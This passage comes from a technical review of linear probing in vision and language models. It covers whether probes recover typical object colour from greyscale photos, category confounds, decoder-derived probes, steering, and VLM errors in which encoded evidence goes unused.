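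Another difference is that the joint mapping makes all 2,526 features share the same 25 dimensions. Broad contrasts, such as animals against tools, help to predict many features at once, so they probably take up most of those dimensions. A separate probe for each attribute can use any direction in the embedding, including one that matters only for that attribute.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also used BERT's input layer, before the model processes context. Gemma's input embeddings did far worse than its later layers, so the input layer may understate what a model encodes. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that the limits they found come from the norms and the methods. This is true of the ceilings, which they computed without BERT, but a better embedding could still widen the gap between real and shuffled features.

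Their argument about similarity does apply to separate probes. A separate probe for "tastes sweet" may also succeed because an unfamiliar fruit lies close to familiar fruits that have the label. The third test gives reason for caution about separate probes too, since an average over 278 attributes could hide a group of probes that found only categories.

### The colour of a grey banana

Colour allows a more controlled test than taste or danger, because researchers can remove it from a photograph and leave the object. The 708 object classes in the test by Chen and colleagues each have one of ten typical colours. Many of the labels came from the database Wikidata, where so many of the candidates were Pokémon characters that the researchers limited these to 50. They converted the photographs to greyscale and evened out the distribution of brightness, so that white objects would not stand out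 as bright. Linear probes then predicted the typical colour of classes that were missing from their training data:

| Encoder | Accuracy on grey images | 95% interval | Drop from colour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 43.8% | 37.0–50.7% | 32.8 points |
| SigLIP | 42.4% | 37.7–47.2% | 39.5 points |
| CLIP | 41.5% | 38.4–44.6% | 34.9 points |
| ViT-MAE | 40.3% | 35.3–45.4% | 35.3 points |
| Swin-V2 | 40.2% | 35.8–44.6% | 37.1 points |

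Always answering "white", the most common colour, would be right 14% of the time. Each result comes from the encoder's best layer, which inflates it slightly, but not enough to explain the lead over 14%. The five encoders have similar accuracy, although only CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions, so captions are not necessary for this ability. Across four sizes of DINOv2, accuracy rose from 41.8% for the smallest to 48.0% for the largest.

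The drop of 33–40 points matters as much as the accuracy that remains, because it shows that a colour probe on ordinary photographs gets much of its accuracy from the colours in the picture. Oneata and colleagues used colour photographs, so their image encoders' lead over text models on colour may be little evidence of how well the encoders represent objects' typical colours.

Some trace of the original colour might survive the conversion to grey, for instance through differences in brightness. Chen and colleagues checked this with Visual-CounterFact, a dataset that pairs photographs of objects with recoloured versions, such as a blue strawberry. After they turned both versions grey, probes could not predict the recoloured object's new colour much better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. But the probes predicted the object's typical colour much more accurately than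 the baseline, with similar results for the original and recoloured photographs. The remaining signal therefore comes from other aspects of the object's appearance, such as its shape, texture or material.

To see how this signal relates to recognising the object, Chen and colleagues compared the predicted colour with the typical colour of the object their other probe predicted, whether or not that object was correct. In later layers, the two colours matched in about 55–65% of cases for every encoder except ViT-MAE, which scored lower. The paper gives no chance level, but unrelated predictions with the dataset's mix of colours would match about 10% of the time.

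The predicted colour fits the predicted object more often than it fits the real object. Similarity between objects would produce this pattern. If an encoder places a picture of a grey daffodil close to pictures of lemons, one probe may predict "lemon" and the other "yellow". Both predictions then depend on which familiar objects the picture resembles.

Other results suggest that probes can predict colour without identifying the exact object. Chen and colleagues also probed vision encoders after further training inside VLMs. After CLIP's encoder was trained inside the VLM mPLUG-Owl, probe accuracy at naming objects in grey pictures fell from 64.4% to 7.0%, while accuracy on typical colour fell from 43.0% to 30.8%. In the VLM Molmo, object accuracy fell from 65.0% to 26.2% and colour accuracy from 43.9% to 36.8%. Either the encoder represents typical colour separately from the object's identity,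 or information about the general kind of object is often enough to predict its colour.

### When object identity is a confound

Chen and colleagues regard the link to object identity as part of having a concept, such as that of a banana, rather than as a confound. Yellow is the typical colour of bananas as a class. A grey photograph of a banana contains no yellow, so the only way to know that the banana is yellow is to recognise what it is, or at least what it resembles. A probe that predicted typical colour independently of the object would have to do something that people can't do either.

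The argument is convincing for the exact object but not for broader kinds. The colour probe was never trained on bananas, so it can't predict "yellow" just by recognising one. The banana's embedding must share something with those of the training objects. It might share a direction with lemons, daffodils and other yellow things, which would be good evidence that the encoder represents typical colour. Or it might reflect a general appearance that bananas share with other fruit, many of which happen to be yellow. The probe would then be right about the banana but would probably also predict "yellow" for an unfamiliar purple fruit.

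The split by object class does not separate these explanations, because other fruits remain in the training data. A useful baseline would be to guess the most common colour in each broad group, such as fruit, flowers or birds. If this baseline reached 40% accuracy, the probes' results could be explained without any representation of typical colour. If it stayed near 14%, the broad groups could explain little of those results.

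The same distinction applies to sweetness and danger. People rely partly on category when they judge that an unfamiliar cake is sweet, so it is not wrong for a probe to do the same. But if the probe classifies lemons and olives as sweet along with cakes, the evidence supports only the claim that the embedding encodes food.

### Tests that could separate the two

Holding out whole supercategories from training stops a probe from relying on familiar kinds of object. When Fircă and colleagues did this, SigLIP kept 32 of its 45 points above chance, so shared supercategories can't explain all the success of attribute probes. But the test doesn't work for the attributes that are easiest to confuse with a kind of object. If all the sweet things are food and food is held out, the probe has no positive examples to learn from.

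A second option is to give the probe the category and measure what the embedding adds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose the general method. They train one probe on a baseline B joined to the embedding x, and another on B joined to a row of zeros, and subtract the scores:

score([B, x]) − score([B, 0]).

They used a word's input embedding as B to measure what grammatical information later layers of language models add. For "tastes sweet", B could be the category label. In the invented example with 100 sweet things among 300 foods, a probe given only the overall frequency of sweetness has a log loss of 0.30 bits per concept. Adding a label for which concepts are foods reduces this to 0.15 bits. The embedding can then reduce the loss by at most the remaining 0.15 bits, by separating sweet foods from other foods.

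The result would depend on how fine the categories are. The category "food" leaves much to explain, but narrowing it to "dessert" leaves little, and making every concept its own category would leave nothing. Researchers would need to report the result at several levels, because no level is uniquely correct.

Testing within a single category avoids the need for a baseline, because the label "animal" applies to every animal and so can't help to rank them. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018) did this with GloVe for nine categories, including animals, clothing and cities, without training a probe. For size, it took the average direction from "small", "little" and "tiny" to "large", "big" and "huge", and ranked the members of a category by how far their vectors extended in that direction.

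Across 52 combinations of category and attribute, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.47. The correlations ranged from −0.15 for the cost of cities to 0.94 for the gender of first names, and were high for the size of animals. GloVe's vectors thus contain some information about size beyond the category. Smaller groups within a category could still account for part of the correlation, for example if the ranking put mammals above insects. On the other hand, six words may define the direction of size poorly, so a trained probe might do better.

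For pictures, VAW is suitable because it gives each object a name and a list of attributes, as de Senneville and colleagues describe. A researcher could train a probe for "striped" on shirts alone and test it on other shirts, then on cushions and cats. Good results on shirts would show that the probe wasn't just detecting shirts, and good results on cats would suggest that it had found something general about stripes.

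Another test uses objects with attributes that are unusual for their kind, such as green bananas or blue strawberries in pictures, and flightless birds among object names. If a probe for "flies" accepts penguins and ostriches along with every other bird, it is probably detecting birds rather than the ability to fly. Its overall F1 might still be high because exceptions are rare, so researchers should score them separately.

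*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* concludes that, under its assumptions, probes can pass such tests reliably only if each embedding is a sum of one vector per property, such as one for shape and one for colour, and changes in different properties are at right angles to each other. A probe that follows the colour direction then gives the same answer whatever the shape.

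The paper tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders by training probes on a tenth of all combinations of properties, such as shape, size and colour, and evaluating them on unseen combinations. Sums of this kind accounted for 40–60% of the relevant variation in the embeddings, compared with 12–42% for an encoder with random weights. Encoders closer to the ideal also predicted the properties of new combinations more accurately. Real encoders thus only partly separate attributes from objects, and a probe may need training examples of several kinds of object to find a direction that works for all of them.

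The cleanest design comes from neuroscience. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, trained a classifier on brain activity from three monkeys looking at red, green and yellow stripes. They then tested it on activity recorded while the monkeys viewed grey pictures of familiar fruit and vegetables, such as strawberries, cabbages and bananas. In six of the seven colour-sensitive areas they studied, the classifier predicted the foods' typical colours better than chance. It could not have relied on the kind of object, because its training data contained no objects.

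Researchers could train a probe on plain coloured patches and test it on grey photographs of bananas, or train it on phrases such as "a yellow square" and test it on the word "banana". If the probe predicted yellow, that would be strong evidence that the embedding represents the attribute itself. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an encoder might use different directions to represent the colour given in the input and the colour typical of an object.

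## Whether the model uses the attributes that a probe recovers

A probe for "is yellow" could classify every banana correctly even if the model did not use the direction in the embedding that the probe measures. Researchers train the probe separately, and the model's later layers may respond to a different direction.

The toy probe for "is yellow", with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, gave "lemon" at (1.0, 0.3) a probability of 0.77. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum x₁ + 2x₂ from the embedding, which is 1.6 for "lemon". Moving "lemon" to (0.0, 0.8) lowers the probe's probability to 0.21, so the probe no longer classifies it as yellow. But the model's output stays the same, because the move is parallel to w and the layer's weights, (1, 2), are at right angles to w, which leaves the sum at 1.6.

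In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found something similar in two small language models. They trained probes for concepts such as toxicity, then traced which components of the computation raised the probe's score and which raised the probability of the next word. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the components that contributed only to the toxicity probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next word. Removing the components that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's components changed the next word in 25% of cases.

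These prompts did not ask whether a text was toxic, so predicting the next word may not have required that information. A model might ignore an attribute in one task and use it in another. CLIP's embeddings, for example, encode which colour belongs to which object, but CLIP barely uses this information when it matches pictures to captions.

To test whether a model uses an attribute that a probe recovers, researchers either compare the probe's predictions with the model's answers to a question, or change the model's internal vectors and check whether its answers change.

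### Probes compared with the model's answers

Chen and colleagues showed their grey photographs of 708 kinds of object to three VLMs and asked for the object's typical colour in one word. They also trained linear probes on each VLM's decoder, the language model that writes the answer, by averaging its vectors at the positions that hold the picture. The table gives the percentage of objects for which the answers and the best probes were right:

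| Test | Molmo | mPLUG-Owl | PaliGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical colour, model's answer | 44.5 | 25.6 | 4.1 |
| Typical colour, probe | 42.7 | 40.6 | 43.2 |
| Name of the object, model's answer | 53.0 | 57.1 | 61.3 |
| Name of the object, probe | 59.7 | 57.5 | 69.9 |

The probes recovered typical colour about equally well from all three models, while the accuracy of the models' answers ranged from 4% to 45%. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will answer. Molmo's answers and probe had similar scores, but this doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found. It might instead identify an object as a banana and then recall from its language training that bananas are yellow.

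Training inside a VLM lowered the probe scores for typical colour in the vision encoders of Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, but in the decoders the scores returned to near those of the original CLIP encoders. Molmo's score recovered in the decoder's first layer. Chen and colleagues checked object names at each stage of mPLUG-Owl, and most of the recovery occurred in the bridge between the encoder and the language model. The score for PaliGemma's encoder barely changed, from 43.3% before this training to 42.9% after.

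With blank pictures, scores were close to those from always guessing the most common colour, so the recovered signal came from the photographs. The decoder receives a photograph only through the vision encoder, so the encoder must have kept the information in a form that a linear probe on averaged patches could not recover well. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) likewise warns that a low score from its own probes on averaged features does not necessarily mean that the information is absent.

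How clearly a model encodes an attribute may also have little to do with whether its answer follows that attribute. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested seven VLMs on cases in which the picture conflicted with the model's expectations. Linear probes on an early layer assigned about the same probability to the visible attribute whether the model's answer followed its expectations or the picture. For LLaVA-v1.5, the averages were 0.650 and 0.653, respectively. The largest difference in any model was about 0.02.

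### Missing and unused evidence

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many of a VLM's errors occur even though the model has encoded the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs from VAW. They counted the right answer as encoded only if one probe located the object and another found the correct attribute in the object's part of the picture.

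Veikherman and colleagues built their attribute probe from the language model's output layer, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. They applied it to the vectors for the picture's patches at every layer of the model. For a red traffic light, they calculated what share of the other colour words ranked below "red", and averaged this over the patches covering the light. Unlike an ordinary linear probe, which takes the vectors themselves as input, their logistic regression combined the averages from all layers into a yes or a no. The scores depend only on the picture, because the patches come before the question and the model processes its input from left to right.

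This probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 for colour on LLaVA and 0.94 on Qwen. Ordinary linear probes reached 0.93 and 0.92, so they would have found much of the same evidence. Shape was the hardest of the three attributes, perhaps because a small patch can show that a table is red and wooden but not that it is round. The best method for locating the object measured how strongly the object's name in the question directed the model's attention to the right region.

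By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were failures to use evidence that the model had encoded. Veikherman and colleagues also calculated lower bounds that allow for mistakes by the probes. They added noise to the object, enough to weaken the evidence but not enough to change the right answer. If q is the share of errors in which the probes found no evidence in the original picture, and r is the share after adding noise, then

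share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − q / r.

For LLaVA, q is 0.156 and the published bound is 77.5%, which implies that r is about 0.69. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

For LLaVA, the bound holds only if the probes wrongly report evidence in at most 31% of the errors where the evidence is missing. They could exceed that rate on hard cases. Suppose an object is orange, but the model's vectors fit "brown" best and "orange" second best. "Orange" still ranks above nine of the other ten colours, so the probe may accept it even though the vectors fit the wrong answer better. Running the same probe on the answer the model gave would show how often this happens.

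Some of the errors may come from the labels. To keep the list of options short, Veikherman and colleagues merged the VAW labels "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" into "triangular", and "cylindrical" into "curved". A model that doesn't call a stop sign triangular would therefore be marked wrong. Colour has fewer such cases, although "beige" counts as white and "tan" as brown. The large share of unused evidence appeared for all three attributes, so odd shape labels can't fully explain it, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the general result.

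### When the question is the problem

A wrong answer may result from a misunderstood question or an answer in the wrong form, rather than from a failure to use knowledge the model has. This is a good explanation for PaliGemma's 4.1% accuracy. Always answering "grey", the rarest typical colour in the dataset, would be right 6.8% of the time. PaliGemma therefore did worse than if it had given the same colour every time, whichever colour that was, although it named 61.3% of the objects correctly. Many of its replies were probably not one of the ten colours or did not answer the question. Chen and colleagues list output format among the things that affect the answers. The 39-point gap between the accuracy of PaliGemma's answers and that of its probe therefore does not measure unused knowledge.

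Format explains much less in the tests by Veikherman and colleagues, because their prompt listed all the possible answers in random order and told the model to reply with exactly one. A model could still handle long lists badly, but it did not have to guess which words would count as correct.

Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B the CUB bird photographs and asked four-option multiple-choice questions about each bird's order, family, genus and species. The model chose the right species for 65.5% of the photographs and was right at all four levels for 43.8%. Linear probes on the model's averaged visual vectors did better on both measures, whether the vectors came from the vision encoder, the bridge or the language model's last layer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or even including the birds' full classification in the prompt, did not fix the model's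 poor results.

The probes were trained on labelled photographs, which gave them an advantage that no prompt removes. A probe can learn which birds belong to an order even if the model never learned the order's name. When Tan and colleagues replaced the picture with the name of the species, Qwen's language model was right at all levels only 63.9% of the time, so it often lacked usable knowledge of the classification. The probes show that the visual vectors distinguish the birds, but not that the model has learned the names and fails to use them. This objection is weaker for colours, because any VLM has learned the word "red". For the CUB birds, Tan and colleagues tested only classification, not the dataset's colour or pattern labels.

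For a fairer comparison on typical colour, researchers could give the model the list of ten colours, try several wordings and compare the probabilities it assigns to the ten words. They could also use the probe's training objects to correct for any general preference for certain words. Asking about the object by name, without a picture, would show whether the model can name its typical colour at all.

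### A probe made from the model's own decoder

Decoder-as-a-Probe, a method by de Senneville and colleagues, identifies the direction in the embedding that the model responds to, which a comparison of scores can't do. For a fixed question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, it measures how small changes in the picture's embeddings change the model's output.

Let v be the average embedding of the patches that cover the object, and v₀ the average of v over a set of sample pictures. The Jacobian J is a matrix that records how strongly each number in the output vector responds to each number in v, also averaged over the sample pictures. Each possible answer t has its own row of weights uₜ in the model's output layer. The score for that answer is then approximately

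zₜ = uₜ · J(v − v₀).

This is a linear probe whose weights for "yellow" are Jᵀu, where u is the vector for that word and Jᵀ is the transpose of J. The sample pictures don't need labels, because the method approximates the model's answers rather than the true ones. It can also give a direction for a colour that appears in none of the sample pictures, as long as the colour's name is a single token.

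De Senneville and colleagues tested whether a direction affects the answer by steering the model. They added a vector pointing from the object's colour towards another colour to the embeddings of the object's patches, then asked about the colour in a new wording. Steering succeeded if the model named the new colour. The table compares methods on four colours with the VLM Qwen3-VL-4B. Emb-Lens, in the first row, compares the picture's embeddings with the model's embeddings of words.

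| Method | Pictures per colour | Colour identified correctly | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emb-Lens | 0 | 51.7% | 6.8% |
| Trained linear probe | 16 | 55.0% | 26.0% |
| Trained linear probe | 256 | – | 57.0% |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 1 | 69.3% | 75.2% |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 16 | 72.5% | 83.5% |

Emb-Lens and the probe trained on 16 pictures were about equally accurate, but steering with the trained probe worked almost four times as often. A direction that reads a colour well can therefore be nearly useless for changing the model's answer. The trained probe improved with more pictures, which suggests that it had failed partly because it had too little training data, and that its direction moved closer to one that affects the model's answer.

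All the methods used steering vectors as long as the object's average embedding. This is a large change, but it was the same length for every method, so length alone doesn't explain the differences between them. However, Decoder-as-a-Probe searches for the direction that changes the answer fastest, so we would expect it to do best on this test. Its success shows that the model can respond to this direction, but not how much the model relies on it when processing ordinary pictures.

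De Senneville and colleagues compared the side effects of steering with trained probes and with Decoder-as-a-Probe, setting each method to a strength at which 40% of attempts succeeded. For yes-or-no attributes, steering with trained probes changed the model's name for the object in 16.8% of cases, against 4.7% with Decoder-as-a-Probe. The trained probes' directions therefore seem to mix the attribute with the kind of object, as critics of probing suspect. The difference was much smaller for colours, materials, shapes and activities (10.9% against 8.7%), for which the trained probes had 256 pictures per concept.

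De Senneville and colleagues also tested indirect questions. For one picture, the model answered that a taxi was moving and cited motion blur as the reason. After they removed the direction for "blurry" from the taxi's patches, the model answered that the taxi had stopped. Blurriness evidently affected the answer to a question that did not mention it, although this is a single example.

Decoder-as-a-Probe only approximates the model. It matched the model's answers to 76.0% of yes-or-no questions about attributes, compared with 68.2% for trained probes and 58.6% for always giving the model's most common answer. When choosing from a large list of words, it matched the model's exact word for about a third of the objects. The model was right about the four colours 90.0% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the approximation, so the model must also use information in ways that a single linear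 map misses.

### Interventions when the answer is wrong

The same approach can test whether evidence that the model apparently didn't use could correct an error. Veikherman and colleagues multiplied the model's relative attention weight on the image patches containing the object by about seven. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which their probes had found the evidence and 12% of those in which they had not. It also made about 5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

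The difference supports the division of errors into missing and unused evidence, but three-quarters of the errors with supposedly unused evidence remained after the change to attention. Attention may have been the wrong part of the model to change, or the evidence may have been weaker than the probe suggested. The corrections among errors with supposedly missing evidence could be due to chance, or the probe may have missed evidence that was there.

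Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, ran a larger set of interventions, on position instead of colour. Each of the 355 pairs of edited construction-site pictures showed the same worker and excavator, with the worker close to the machine in one picture and safely away from it in the other. Zhou asked two VLMs whether the worker was in danger of being struck. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly reported a hazard in 74% of the safe pictures, and InternVL3.5-8B did so in all of them.

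On pairs that were not in the training data, linear probes separated near from far with ROC areas of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. The models' own hazard scores, which measure how strongly a model favours "hazard" over "safe", reached only 0.68 and 0.63. A general preference for one of the two words can't explain the gap, because the ROC area doesn't depend on a threshold.

Distance had some effect on the models' hazard scores. The near picture scored higher in 79% of Qwen's pairs and 73% of InternVL's. But the presence of both worker and machine affected Qwen's score more than the distance between them. Adding a distant worker to a picture of an excavator raised the score by 1.48, while moving the worker close to the machine raised it by only another 0.62. A model can therefore use an attribute too weakly to change its answer.

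Zhou then looked for the parts of Qwen responsible. Switching off eight of the attention heads (units that move information between positions) most sensitive to distance reduced the difference between near and far scores by about 11%, while switching off eight comparison heads had almost no effect. Swapping the late internal state at the end of the prompt between the two pictures of a pair reversed the difference, which shows that this state carries the contrast the answer depends on. Zhou found no single neuron or group of heads that caused the false alarms. Steering against a direction that distinguished false alarms from correct "safe" answers added only 0.3 points to the share of safe pictures that Qwen cleared.

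Any change that makes a model answer "safe" more often will clear more safe pictures but also miss more hazards. Zhou therefore compared each intervention with requiring a higher hazard score. The one kind that clearly did better steered Qwen towards "safe" only when the distance probe indicated that the worker was far away. At the strongest setting, Qwen cleared 57.5% of the safe pictures while still detecting 77.5% of the hazards. A stricter threshold that detected as many hazards cleared only 35.5%. The same steering without the probe gave little or no advantage over a stricter threshold. This type of steering never changed InternVL's answers, because the model's bias towards "hazard" was too strong.

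For the edited pictures, Qwen's internal vectors thus contained information that could have improved its answers, although an outside probe had to supply it to the decision. On 140 unedited photographs, half of them showing a real hazard, the distance probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.52, close to chance. The probe may have learned a cue specific to the edited scenes, or ordinary photographs, with several workers and varied viewpoints, may need a different probe. Without a probe that works on ordinary photographs, it is unclear from the study whether Qwen encodes the distance in them but fails to use it, or does not encode it.
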